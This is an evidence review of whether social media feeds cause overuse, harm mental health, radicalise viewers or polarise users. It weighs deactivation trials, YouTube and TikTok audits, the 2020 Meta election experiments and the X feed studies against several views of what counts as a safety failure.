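Surveys alone can't establish overuse. People who say they spend too long on their phones also say they exercise too little, and they may not mind either problem much. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an experiment, run in 2020 and first published in 2022, that looked at what people do when offered a way to cut down. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers call all of this social media, although people also use browsers for much else.

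To measure habit formation, in which use today leads to more use later, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group. The most likely explanation is that using the apps less for three weeks had weakened the habit.

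A habit becomes a problem when people plan to do less of it and then fail to follow through, which economists call a self-control problem. To measure this, Allcott and colleagues gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app that took effect the next day. The tool only takes options away, so someone who always sticks to their plans has no use for it. Yet 89% of those offered the tool used it, and the group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep it for three more weeks.

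Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than twice the reduction the limits achieved, so the estimate depends on the model as well as the experiment. Some gap is expected because some versions of the tool let people override their limits. The effect also varied widely, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

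The participants were volunteers, and the researchers guided them through setting their limits, which probably made the tool more effective than it would be if a company put it deep in a menu. But the estimate rises when the researchers reweight the sample to resemble the American population. The experiment also predates much of the growth of short videos and included nobody under 18.

People may still be better off with the apps despite overuse on this scale. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year, but cite other estimates that a single platform gives those users between $50 billion and over $300 billion of value a year.

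### The argument over "addiction"

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American adults who use Instagram, in research summarised in Nature Asia's *Psychology* (2025). While 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, only 2%, about eight people, had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction, such as cravings, withdrawal and continued use despite harm. Anderson and Wood think most heavy use is habit, and suspect that the news media encourage people to call it addiction. Over three years they found 4,383 American news articles that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit".

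They also tested whether calling use an addiction is itself harmful. In a second sample of 824 users, those prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and the platform more.

The 2% is compatible with the finding by Allcott and colleagues that 41% of their participants often or always had at least one sign of severe addiction. Participants needed only one sign to be counted in the 41%, and a person who regularly loses sleep to her phone may have none of the others. The question was also about smartphones in general.

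Clinicians have no agreed threshold for social media addiction. Esther Rincón, a psychologist commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), said that neither of the main diagnostic manuals includes it. She nevertheless sees very serious cases, including children who are failing at school. Natalia Martín-María, another commentator, noted that the survey's participants were 44 on average, so the 2% is weak evidence about teenagers.

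The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi would reserve the word "addiction" for the small number of people who can't stop using social media even though it seriously impairs their lives. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes her argument that this precision helps hold platforms accountable, because calling average use an addiction shifts attention from how platforms are designed to diagnosing individuals.

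Whether heavy use counts as an addiction matters less to a safety assessor than the debate over the word suggests. Use can be compulsive without being an addiction, and the demand for limits is good evidence that many adults' use is at least close to compulsive. If these adults aren't addicted, the harm is milder, which affects how much of it is acceptable.

### What happens when people leave

To find out whether social media use harms mental health, researchers pay some people to stop and compare them with people who continue. The largest such study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in the United States, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for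 the six weeks before the 2020 election. The rest received $25 to deactivate for only the first week. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

Afterwards, participants reported how much of the time they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested.

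A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. Dividing an effect by it lets researchers compare studies that used different questionnaires, but the result is hard to interpret by itself. If 100 people stood in line from least to most content, an improvement of 0.060 standard deviations would move someone in the middle past about two others. On the survey, the average effect across both platforms was equivalent to about four people in every 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". That isn't negligible for something people can do without a therapist. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, so leaving Facebook did about 22% as much good, and leaving Instagram about 15%.

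An average improvement of 0.06 could mean that everybody improved by 0.06, or that one person in ten improved by 0.6, more than twice the effect of a typical treatment, and the rest not at all. Allcott and colleagues found a larger improvement, of 0.111, among women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram. They had not planned that comparison in advance, although they chose it because of public concern about young women.

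Other experiments give a range of results.

| Experiment | People | What changed | Improvement (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook deactivation, 2020 election | 19,857 | Six weeks off instead of one | 0.060 (mood) |
| Instagram deactivation, 2020 election | 15,585 | Six weeks off instead of one | 0.041 (mood) |
| Payments in "Digital Addiction" | About 2,000 in the whole experiment | 39% less use for three weeks | 0.09 (well-being) |
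| Limits in "Digital Addiction" | As above | About 17% less use for six weeks | 0.04 (well-being; may be chance) |
| 32 smaller trials, pooled | 5,544 | Various reductions | 0.19 (depression), 0.28 (anxiety) |

The pooled figure comes from a meta-analysis by Burnell and colleagues, which combined the results of 32 trials. It is several times the effect in the election study, which had more than six times as many participants as all those trials together. The pooled figure may be too high because small trials with striking results are more likely to be published, or because people who know they are on a "detox" expect to feel better. The election study reduced the second problem by having its control group leave for a week too. But the difference could also be real. One trial recruited 220 distressed young Americans, who may have had more to gain than the average Facebook user.

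The election study probably understates the effects of feeds, for a different reason. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way, so the experiment mostly compared one set of apps with another. Each participant also left while their friends stayed, and fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited took part.

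### Haidt's seven lines and Przybylski's doubts

The best-known case against the platforms comes from the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch, in a chapter of the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026*. Their "product safety question" is whether ordinary use puts adolescents at substantially higher risk of mental illness or regularly exposes them to serious direct harms such as sexual extortion. They answer yes and present seven lines of evidence, as if to a jury.

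The first three are testimony from young people, from the adults around them and from company insiders. In one of their surveys, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 27 wished that TikTok had never been invented. The other four are academic:

- Surveys at a single time. Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, girls who used social media for five or more hours a day were 2.65 times as likely to have signs of depression as girls who used it for less than one.
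- Studies that follow people over time. Heavy use among 6,595 American adolescents predicted later increases in symptoms such as anxiety and depression.
- Experiments in which people cut down, including the 32 pooled trials.
- Natural experiments. In Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, mental health worsened as fast internet arrived, especially among young women.

Haidt and Rausch think the lines of evidence are stronger together because they have different weaknesses. Testimony shows only what people believe. Surveys can't show whether social media makes girls depressed or depressed girls use it more. Studies of fast internet can't isolate the effect of Instagram, because fast internet also brings games and pornography. The experiments are the best evidence of cause, but they have to use young adults in place of children. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* (2026), a shorter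 version of the argument, acknowledges that researchers can't ethically assign children to years of social media.

Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at Oxford, has long been sceptical of such conclusions. *From social media to artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, argues that persistent flaws in the research led to a "misunderstanding of social media harms", and that researchers should fix them before studying what AI does to children. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026), another chapter of the happiness report, examines how three American bodies summarised the science. Of the 355 papers on social media that these bodies cited, only about 17% used methods that could plausibly show cause and effect. Only four academic papers of any kind appeared in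 all three summaries.

The two camps disagree least about the facts. After Babel reports wide agreement that heavy users are more likely to be depressed and anxious. The camps differ somewhat on studies that follow people over time. Haidt and Rausch consider the findings consistent, while Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski describe the effects as small or mixed.

They disagree more about method. Haidt and Rausch object that sceptics "blend" results that should be kept separate. A review of 226 studies found a correlation of only 0.01 between social media use and overall well-being, but 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. Even a correlation of 0.13 is small, since use would account for less than 2% of the variation in depression. But the heaviest users, who would matter most to a safety assessor, could still face double the risk despite a weak correlation across all users. The psychologist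 Chris Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found that cutting down had an average benefit of 0.088, which could have been chance. When other researchers divided his data by the length of the break, breaks of less than a week made people feel worse and longer ones made them feel better, by 0.156.

Analysing girls and boys separately, or long and short breaks, is sensible, but researchers who can divide the data in many ways will sometimes find an effect by chance. Such results are more convincing when the researchers name the group beforehand. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski add that most studies rely on people's own unreliable reports of their screen time, and that an hour on a phone is also an hour not spent sleeping, exercising or with other people. Measuring only phone use can't show which of these caused any harm.

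The deepest disagreement is about the burden of proof. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, in which the more probable side wins. They reason that if they are wrong, children will merely have waited until 16 to open an account, but if the sceptics are wrong, millions will have become ill. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski warn that policies built on overstated evidence may fail or do unintended harm, and may reduce public trust in scientists. Two of the bodies they studied reached different conclusions. The National Academies found that the research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level, and cautioned against strict age limits. The US Surgeon General found too little evidence that social media was "sufficiently safe", and wanted to limit children's access. Both findings can be true, because the National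 Academies looked for proof of harm and the Surgeon General looked for proof of safety.

Haidt and Rausch's position is weakest where they set benefits aside. They say that whether some users benefit is irrelevant to whether a product is safe, as it would be for alcohol. But regulators accept side effects in a medicine that they would not accept in a sweet, because the medicine does more good. In an American survey they cite, 52% of teenagers said social media made them feel more accepted or supported. Waiting until 16 to use it would significantly harm an isolated teenager who lost her only friends as a result.

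Haidt and Rausch also argue that social media contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness among Western adolescents in the 2010s. That is harder to show because, according to the same happiness report, young people's well-being has fallen only in Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, although social media is just as common elsewhere.

### Is the ranking to blame?

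Someone who deactivates an account loses the ranking, other people's posts and the notifications all at once. To isolate the effect of the ranking, researchers have to change the feed without restricting access to the platform. Few experiments do this, and even fewer also measure mental health.

Ranking affects how much people use a platform. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and found that switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement. This doesn't show that people regretted the extra use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song distinguish addictive features, which users would choose in advance to do without, from features that are simply engaging. Both kinds raise engagement, and the economists call for more research that can tell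 them apart.

In another field experiment, researchers altered what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election, adding material meant to bridge political divides. Average use of each platform changed by less than half a minute a day, and the researchers found no effect on well-being. They designed the change to reduce hostility between partisans, so the experiment is a poor test of whether a feed built to hold attention makes people ill.

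Some evidence suggests causes other than ranking. Students' mental health got worse as Facebook spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005, but the site had no news feed then, so an engagement-ranked feed didn't cause the harm. Comparing themselves with others may have. People may also overuse a platform because everyone they know is there. A 2023 study led by Leonardo Bursztyn found that American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram, but were willing to pay to have most students on their campus, themselves included, give up the apps.

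Other evidence suggests that ranking contributes to harm, but it is weak. In Latin America, people who use platforms built for keeping in touch tend to be happier, while heavy users of platforms with algorithmic feeds tend to be less happy, but this may be because unhappy people prefer to watch strangers. After Babel quotes a senior data scientist at Meta who worried that aiming for more sessions "incentivizes us to make our product more addictive" and compared the rewards to those of a slot machine. The scientist was well placed to know, but was expressing a fear rather than reporting a test. The American Psychological Association stated that infinite scroll is particularly risky for young people, but when Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski checked the source it cited, they found a study of self-control among Mexican-American teenagers that drew no conclusions about social media. The Los Angeles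 jury that found Meta and Google negligent was judging only one young woman's case.

### What would settle it

For adults, the main uncertainty is how much overuse there is. Researchers could offer a random sample of all users, including users of short-video apps, limits on their use and see who still kept them a year later. Teenagers are harder to study this way because, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song point out, they may not yet have settled views about how much use is good for them, and so may have no intended level of use to exceed.

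To settle the dispute about mental health, researchers need experiments in which whole schools or groups of friends cut down together for months, with girls and heavy users specified in advance as subgroups to analyse. If a large trial of this kind found no effect, it would seriously weaken Haidt and Rausch's case, while an effect of 0.2 or more would be hard for sceptics to dismiss. Australia created a rough substitute in December 2025, when it raised the minimum age for ten platforms from 13 to 16. Researchers can compare teenagers on either side of the age limit, although some of the younger ones will evade the ban and some of the older ones will have friends who are no longer on the platforms.

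To test the effect of ranking, a platform could randomly assign users to one of four versions of the same app, with the feed ordered by predicted engagement or by time, and with autoplay on or off. Everyone would keep the same friends and follow the same accounts. Researchers would compare users' sleep, mood and the hours they regretted spending on the app, and ask which version they wanted for the next month. If people stayed longest on the engagement-ranked version, slept worse and then asked to leave it, the ranking would be to blame for much of the harm. Companies already run A/B tests on their feeds, so they could start this one quickly, but outside researchers would need their cooperation or a law that compelled it.

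## Do feeds radicalise or polarise people?

Researchers know more about how ranking affects people's politics than about how it affects their mental health, because several teams have studied polarisation by changing a feed and then asking its users how they felt about the other party. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on radicalisation, and no ethics committee would approve one designed to radicalise volunteers. Researchers instead use old comments, browser records and fake accounts, which mostly show what people see rather than what they come to believe.

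### Exposure, belief and violence

Someone may watch a white nationalist's video because he agrees with it, is curious, or is writing an article about it. Most people who agree with such a video never hurt anyone. Exposure, belief and violence are therefore separate outcomes, and a feed could increase exposure without much affecting belief or violence.

The risk of violence depends on how many viewers adopt extremist beliefs and act on them, as well as how many see the videos. Suppose a feed leads 10,000 people to extremist videos they would not otherwise have found. If one in 100 adopts the beliefs, and one in 100 of those converts turns violent, the feed has produced one attacker. If both rates are three in 100, it has produced nine. Researchers have rough estimates of exposure for a few platforms, but hardly any evidence about the other two rates.

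### YouTube before 2019

Early concern about radicalisation focused on YouTube. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that its recommendations might make it one of the century's most powerful instruments of radicalisation. Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) made the first large attempt to test this in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*. They sorted political channels into three groups. "Intellectual Dark Web" channels discussed subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. "Alt-lite" channels disowned white supremacy but often entertained its ideas, and "alt-right" channels promoted goals such as a whites-only state.

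Viewing histories are private, so the researchers collected 72 million public comments and tracked who moved between groups. Among people who had commented only on the two milder groups in 2017 and whom the researchers could still track a year later, about 12%, or more than 60,000 people, had commented on an alt-right video. This compares with about 5% of people who had commented only on mainstream media channels. Roughly 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder groups. Most commenters seem to have been sympathetic, since only 5 of 900 randomly chosen comments criticised the video.

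This is good evidence that many people moved towards more extreme channels, but it does not show that recommendations moved them. Someone who enjoys arguments about race and IQ is more likely to go looking for the alt-right than someone who watches a fashion magazine's channel. To examine the algorithm itself, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected over two million recommendations and simulated a user who clicked on them at random. When the simulated user started from an alt-lite channel and followed five channel recommendations, it came across an alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts. When it followed video recommendations instead, this happened about once in 2,000 attempts.

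The researchers gathered these recommendations without logging in, so YouTube had no history to personalise them with. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) argues that such tests probably underestimate the problem, because an account with no history never starts the feedback loop that real users get. The simulation also covers only a few months of 2019, and YouTube was changing its system that year. The company later claimed to have halved the time people spent watching "borderline" material through recommendations.

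### YouTube after 2019

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) studied real viewers of the changed system. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 American adults let software in their browsers record the videos they watched and the ones YouTube recommended alongside them. Only 6% watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. These viewers tended to be people who had shown hostility to women in a survey two years earlier. Many subscribed to the channels, and about half of the views began with a link from outside YouTube.

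Chen and colleagues also counted how many participants went down a "rabbit hole", which they defined strictly. The participant had to follow a recommendation to an extremist channel or to an "alternative" one, a milder category that included Joe Rogan's. The new channel had to be of a more extreme type than the one they were watching, and they could not already subscribe to any channel of that type. Only 3% of participants did this even once in the study, and 1% reached an extremist channel this way.

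YouTube has about 250 million users in the United States, so the same 1% rate among all of them would mean 2.5 million people in five months. But the estimate is rough, because 1% of this sample is only about a dozen people, and watching one video doesn't mean someone has been converted. Chen and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound. They also note that the most susceptible people may have become radicalised before 2019, which would leave fewer for a study in 2020 to find.

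Records like these cannot show what the same people would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, found a way to estimate it. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of nearly 88,000 Americans, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history they ran four bots, which are programs that operate an account as a person would:

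1. All four bots watched the same 60 videos that the real person had watched, so YouTube had the same evidence about each bot's tastes.
2. One bot went on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three ignored the person and picked 60 videos by rule. One always took the top recommendation beside the current video, one took a random recommendation from the same list, and one took a random video from the homepage.

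The three bots that followed YouTube's recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the bot that copied the human, the opposite of what we would expect if the recommendations pulled people towards extremes. The difference was slight for people with centrist tastes and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the list beside the video within 30 to 40 videos, although a few stayed on the homepage until the end of the experiment.

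This is the best evidence about what YouTube's recommender did after 2019, and it counts against the idea that the system pushes typical viewers towards fringe videos. The design shows that the recommender was not leading a viewer further than he would have gone himself, but it cannot show how he came to want far-right videos, which matters for the alignment view. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the difference between the human's choices and the bots' as the human's own preference, although YouTube might already have been influencing the viewer's tastes for years before they copied his history.

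The experiment also covered only desktop computers and compressed months of viewing into two or three days. Because it reported averages, it does not rule out that the recommender radicalises a few people while moderating most people's viewing.

### Audits of short video

The results from YouTube may not apply to TikTok. A YouTube viewer in 2020 usually chose the next video from a list, whereas TikTok plays the next one and lets the user skip it. Researchers have therefore audited short-video feeds separately, mostly with "sock puppets", fake accounts that imitate a user with a chosen interest.

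Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 such accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. A language model decided how each account would behave. It read a video's description and transcript, and if the video matched the account's assigned interest and opinion, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. In one part of the audit, the researchers gave 32 accounts an interest in a contested subject, with half the accounts on each side of it. These accounts also watched cooking videos whenever TikTok offered them. Over 15 days, the eight accounts for each subject received very different amounts of what they had shown an interest in:

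| Interest | Videos on that subject |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Flat-earth theory | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

For the first three subjects, cooking videos took over the feed. Vaccination is about as popular on TikTok as American politics, but the accounts interested in politics received 40 times as many videos on their subject as those interested in vaccination, which suggests that TikTok limited recommendations on topics that attract misinformation. The political accounts mostly saw videos from their own side, but their feeds did not become more one-sided over time. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) describes a similar shift away from politics. Chains of recommendations that began with videos about Taiwan's election or the South China Sea dispute soon led mainly to entertainment.

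Other tests had worse results. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025) summarises a TikTok experiment in which, within five days, misogynistic videos became four times as likely to appear. Little (2025), in *We interacted with Nick Fuentes content on TikTok*, reports that a feed quickly filled with pro-Nazi videos after a test user engaged with clips of Fuentes, a white nationalist streamer. The test was informal, the user had sought out the clips, and Little works for Media Matters, a progressive group that campaigns against right-wing misinformation. Even so, the contrast with the flat-earth accounts suggests that how far a feed leads someone depends heavily on the subject, perhaps because companies' filters recognise some subjects better than others.

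Auditors have also looked for partisan bias, with conflicting results. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) trained accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia on up to 400 videos favouring one party, then recorded what TikTok recommended over the next six days. Across 323 runs, Republican accounts received about 12% more videos that suited their side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received 7.5% more videos from the opposing side. Videos attacking the other party accounted for most of the imbalance. *Nature* published the final version, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026). Test accounts run by Sitra, a Finnish public fund, were also shown right-wing posts most often on several platforms, according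 to Politis' *Study Finds TikTok, Instagram And X Push More Right-Wing Content*.

In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues used four of their TikTok accounts to watch left-wing and right-wing American videos equally. TikTok sent these accounts mostly videos opposed to the right, and the share of such videos rose from roughly 85% to 90% over nine days. The researchers suspect that the news at the time explains some of this.

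Such contradictions are normal in this kind of research, as Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) showed in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*. They spent about nine person-months trying to repeat earlier audits and found that the results often held only for a short time. Changing the topics slightly, or measuring the same data differently, could reverse a conclusion. In some of their tests, TikTok may not have registered the bots' likes at all. An audit therefore describes what one version of a feed showed one kind of fake user in a particular month.

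A bot has no beliefs to change, so none of these audits can also show whether a person who received the same videos would have been persuaded, let alone become violent. The best-known case linking a feed to mass violence, in Myanmar, did not come from an audit or a trial. The evidence on radicalisation shows that feeds sometimes deliver extremist material to people who have shown an interest in it and seldom to people who have not, but nobody knows how often it changes anyone's mind.

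### Facebook's 2018 change

Much of the debate about polarisation stems from Facebook's decision in January 2018 to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", which gave heavy weight to comments and reshares. The Wall Street Journal, which published many of the documents that Frances Haugen leaked, reported in 2021 that European political parties had complained to Facebook about the effects. One Polish party estimated that the share of its posts that were negative rose from 50% to 80% after the change. It blamed the new ranking, which rewarded attacks.

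The Polish estimate is evidence that the ranking changed how politicians campaigned, but it doesn't measure whether Polish voters came to dislike each other more. Facebook changed the feed for nearly everyone at once, so researchers have no comparable group of users who kept the old one. Partisan hostility in the United States had also already been growing for decades before 2018. A trial that alters the feeds of a few thousand people would not capture this effect either, because that is too few for a party to rewrite its posts.

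### The 2020 election experiments

Two years later, Meta let academics run a controlled test by altering the feeds of consenting users around the 2020 American election. Andrew Guess and colleagues, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), moved some people from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. Their samples included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts. The researchers detected no effect on affective polarisation or on opinions about political issues.

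Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested whether echo chambers polarise people in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). For three months, they showed some 23,000 Facebook users about a third less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. This did not measurably change how those users felt about the other party or how extreme their opinions were.

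Meta presented the findings as support for its view that its platforms do not cause harmful polarisation. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues published *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a critique of the chronological-feed experiment. After the election on 3 November, Facebook had temporarily changed its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud, and these emergency measures were in force during much of the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues showed that the share of misinformation in users' feeds fell during that period, so the control group's "normal" feed contained less misinformation than usual.

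Their criticism bears most directly on Guess and colleagues' finding that untrustworthy news was less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. It bears less directly on the polarisation result, but if the emergency measures also removed some of the angriest material, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually calm ranked one and may have missed a difference that exists in ordinary months. The critique is a reason to doubt that the result applies to other periods, but it is not evidence that Facebook's ordinary feed polarised people.

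### Three experiments on X

Later researchers worked without a platform's permission. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues studied 806 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They collected posts from each person's ranked feed and posts the same person would have seen in a chronological feed. Participants rated the posts without being told which feed each came from. Among political posts, 62% of those in the ranked feed expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Participants said the posts in the ranked feed made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer its political posts to the chronological ones.

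This shows which posts Twitter's ranking selected and how people reacted to each one, but those reactions may pass within minutes. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested for a more lasting effect, and *Science* published a version of the study in 2025. In the summer before the 2024 election, the researchers recruited 1,256 American partisans who used X and whose feeds contained at least some politics. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model, which gave each political post one point for each of eight features it contained, such as contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with four or more points counted as hostile, and on average they made up about a tenth of what participants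 saw.

After three days of normal use, the extension changed some participants' feeds for a week. One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group because the extension pushed them far down the feed. Another saw 23% more because the extension added about 11 a day. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. The margins of error were wide, and both effects were only just distinguishable from zero, but they went in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts were the cause. Three-quarters of participants did not notice the extension affecting their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

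Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan dislike. This gives a sense of scale, but nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted or grown with another week. Short surveys inside the feed measured about five points less anger on a 100-point scale among people who saw fewer hostile posts, and about five points more among people who saw more. Neither difference was statistically significant in the final survey, which is a reason for caution about how long the effects last. The researchers also found no significant change in how much people used X or how often they liked and shared posts. A company might therefore be able to reduce hostile posts at little commercial cost, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss.

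The extension ranked posts by rules that the researchers chose, so this experiment does not show what X's own algorithm does to people. Gauthier and colleagues tested X's algorithm in the seven-week experiment mentioned earlier, which randomly assigned people to a ranked or a chronological feed. About a quarter of their 4,965 participants had been using the chronological feed and the rest the ranked one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

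Neither change affected affective polarisation. Switching the algorithm on did move people's opinions, and in one direction. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans emphasised, such as immigration and crime;
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable;
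- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

Republicans and independents accounted for most of the movement. Switching the algorithm off had no such effect, possibly because people still followed the accounts it had introduced. X's algorithm showed users 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared even in their chronological feeds. Another possibility is that people who had chosen the chronological feed were easier to influence. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but acknowledge that they could not rule this out.

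### How all of these results can be true

The five experiments look contradictory only if they all tested the same thing.

| Experiment | People | Change to the feed | Length | Dislike of the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | About 44,000 on Facebook and Instagram | Ranked to chronological | Three months | No detectable change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | About 23,000 on Facebook | A third less from like-minded sources | Three months | No detectable change |
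| Milli and colleagues | 806 on Twitter | None; people rated posts from both feeds | One survey | Worse after reading ranked posts |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X | Fewer or more hostile posts | One week | Fell or rose by about two degrees |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X | Algorithm on or off | Seven weeks | No detectable change |

A chronological feed changes many things at once. In the Facebook experiment it reduced incivility but increased the amount of politics, and the two effects may have cancelled out. Reducing posts from like-minded friends doesn't control what replaces them, which could be a neighbour's thoughtful disagreement or an opponent's insults. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the type of content they suspected of polarising people, so they had a better chance of detecting its effect, even with a small sample.

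The effect of a ranked feed may also depend on whether people already use one. Everyone in the 2020 experiments had probably used one for years, so the experiments could measure only the effect of stopping. Gauthier and colleagues found that stopping had no effect on X either, although starting changed opinions. Their explanation is that people keep the accounts they have come to follow. They add that people who left Facebook altogether in 2018 became less polarised, which fits this explanation because leaving removes those accounts too.

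Milli and colleagues found that ranking raised the share of hostile political posts by about a fifth, from 38% to 46%. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, a similar increase made people more than two degrees colder towards the other party. These figures suggest that switching X's algorithm on should increase dislike a little, yet Gauthier and colleagues estimated an effect very close to zero, with a small margin of error. The samples may explain the difference. Piccardi and colleagues recruited people with political feeds during an election campaign and told them to use X daily, while Gauthier and colleagues accepted anyone who used it several times a month, in a year without a national election. X's algorithm also adds a lot of entertainment, which may dilute the hostility. Or the effect may fade as people get used to a new feed. An experiment that lasted several months and surveyed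 people every week could distinguish a brief effect from no effect.

The evidence so far supports less than critics of feeds usually claim. Hostile posts make opposing partisans somewhat colder towards each other, and at least one platform's ranking has favoured such posts. No experiment has shown that a platform's ranking as a whole increases lasting dislike between partisans, and only the experiment on X has shown that switching on a feed's algorithm can shift political opinions.

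### What each view of safety would need to see

Anyone who counts every harm from an AI system as a safety matter needs evidence that the system caused the harm, but not that the harm was very severe. For polarisation, a version of the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues in which partisan dislike rose would be enough. For radicalisation, they would need a repeat of the bot experiment in which the bots that followed recommendations watched more extreme videos than the humans did, along with evidence that such videos persuade people. Engineers who use STPA could act on less evidence. If they had adopted the constraint against ranking posts higher for expressing contempt, the comparison by Milli and colleagues would be a reason to investigate whether Twitter had broken it. They would still have to find out whether the ranking favoured contempt itself or something that tends to come with it,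 such as many replies.

Under the York group's definition, only the effects of polarisation on individuals can count, such as the anger that Piccardi and colleagues found hostile posts cause. That effect was five points on a 100-point scale and disappeared within days, which is probably an acceptable risk for most users. To show a safety failure, an assessor would need to find a group whose distress was severe or lasting. Radicalisation would count if recommendations made attacks more likely, but no existing method can measure that. If a company simply prohibited its feed from recommending violent propaganda, an audit would be enough to discover a failure. A result like the one from Little's test should prompt a proper audit.

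On the alignment view, a feed should serve what people want. The clearest evidence of a mismatch comes from the experiment by Milli and colleagues, in which users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking algorithm selected for them. YouTube's recommendations were milder than what heavy far-right viewers chose for themselves, so they served those viewers' current tastes badly, though a safety assessor would probably welcome that. The shift in opinions on X again raises the problem of whether to judge a feed by users' earlier or later preferences. The people who began following conservative activists kept following them, which suggests that they liked the result, although they had not asked for it.

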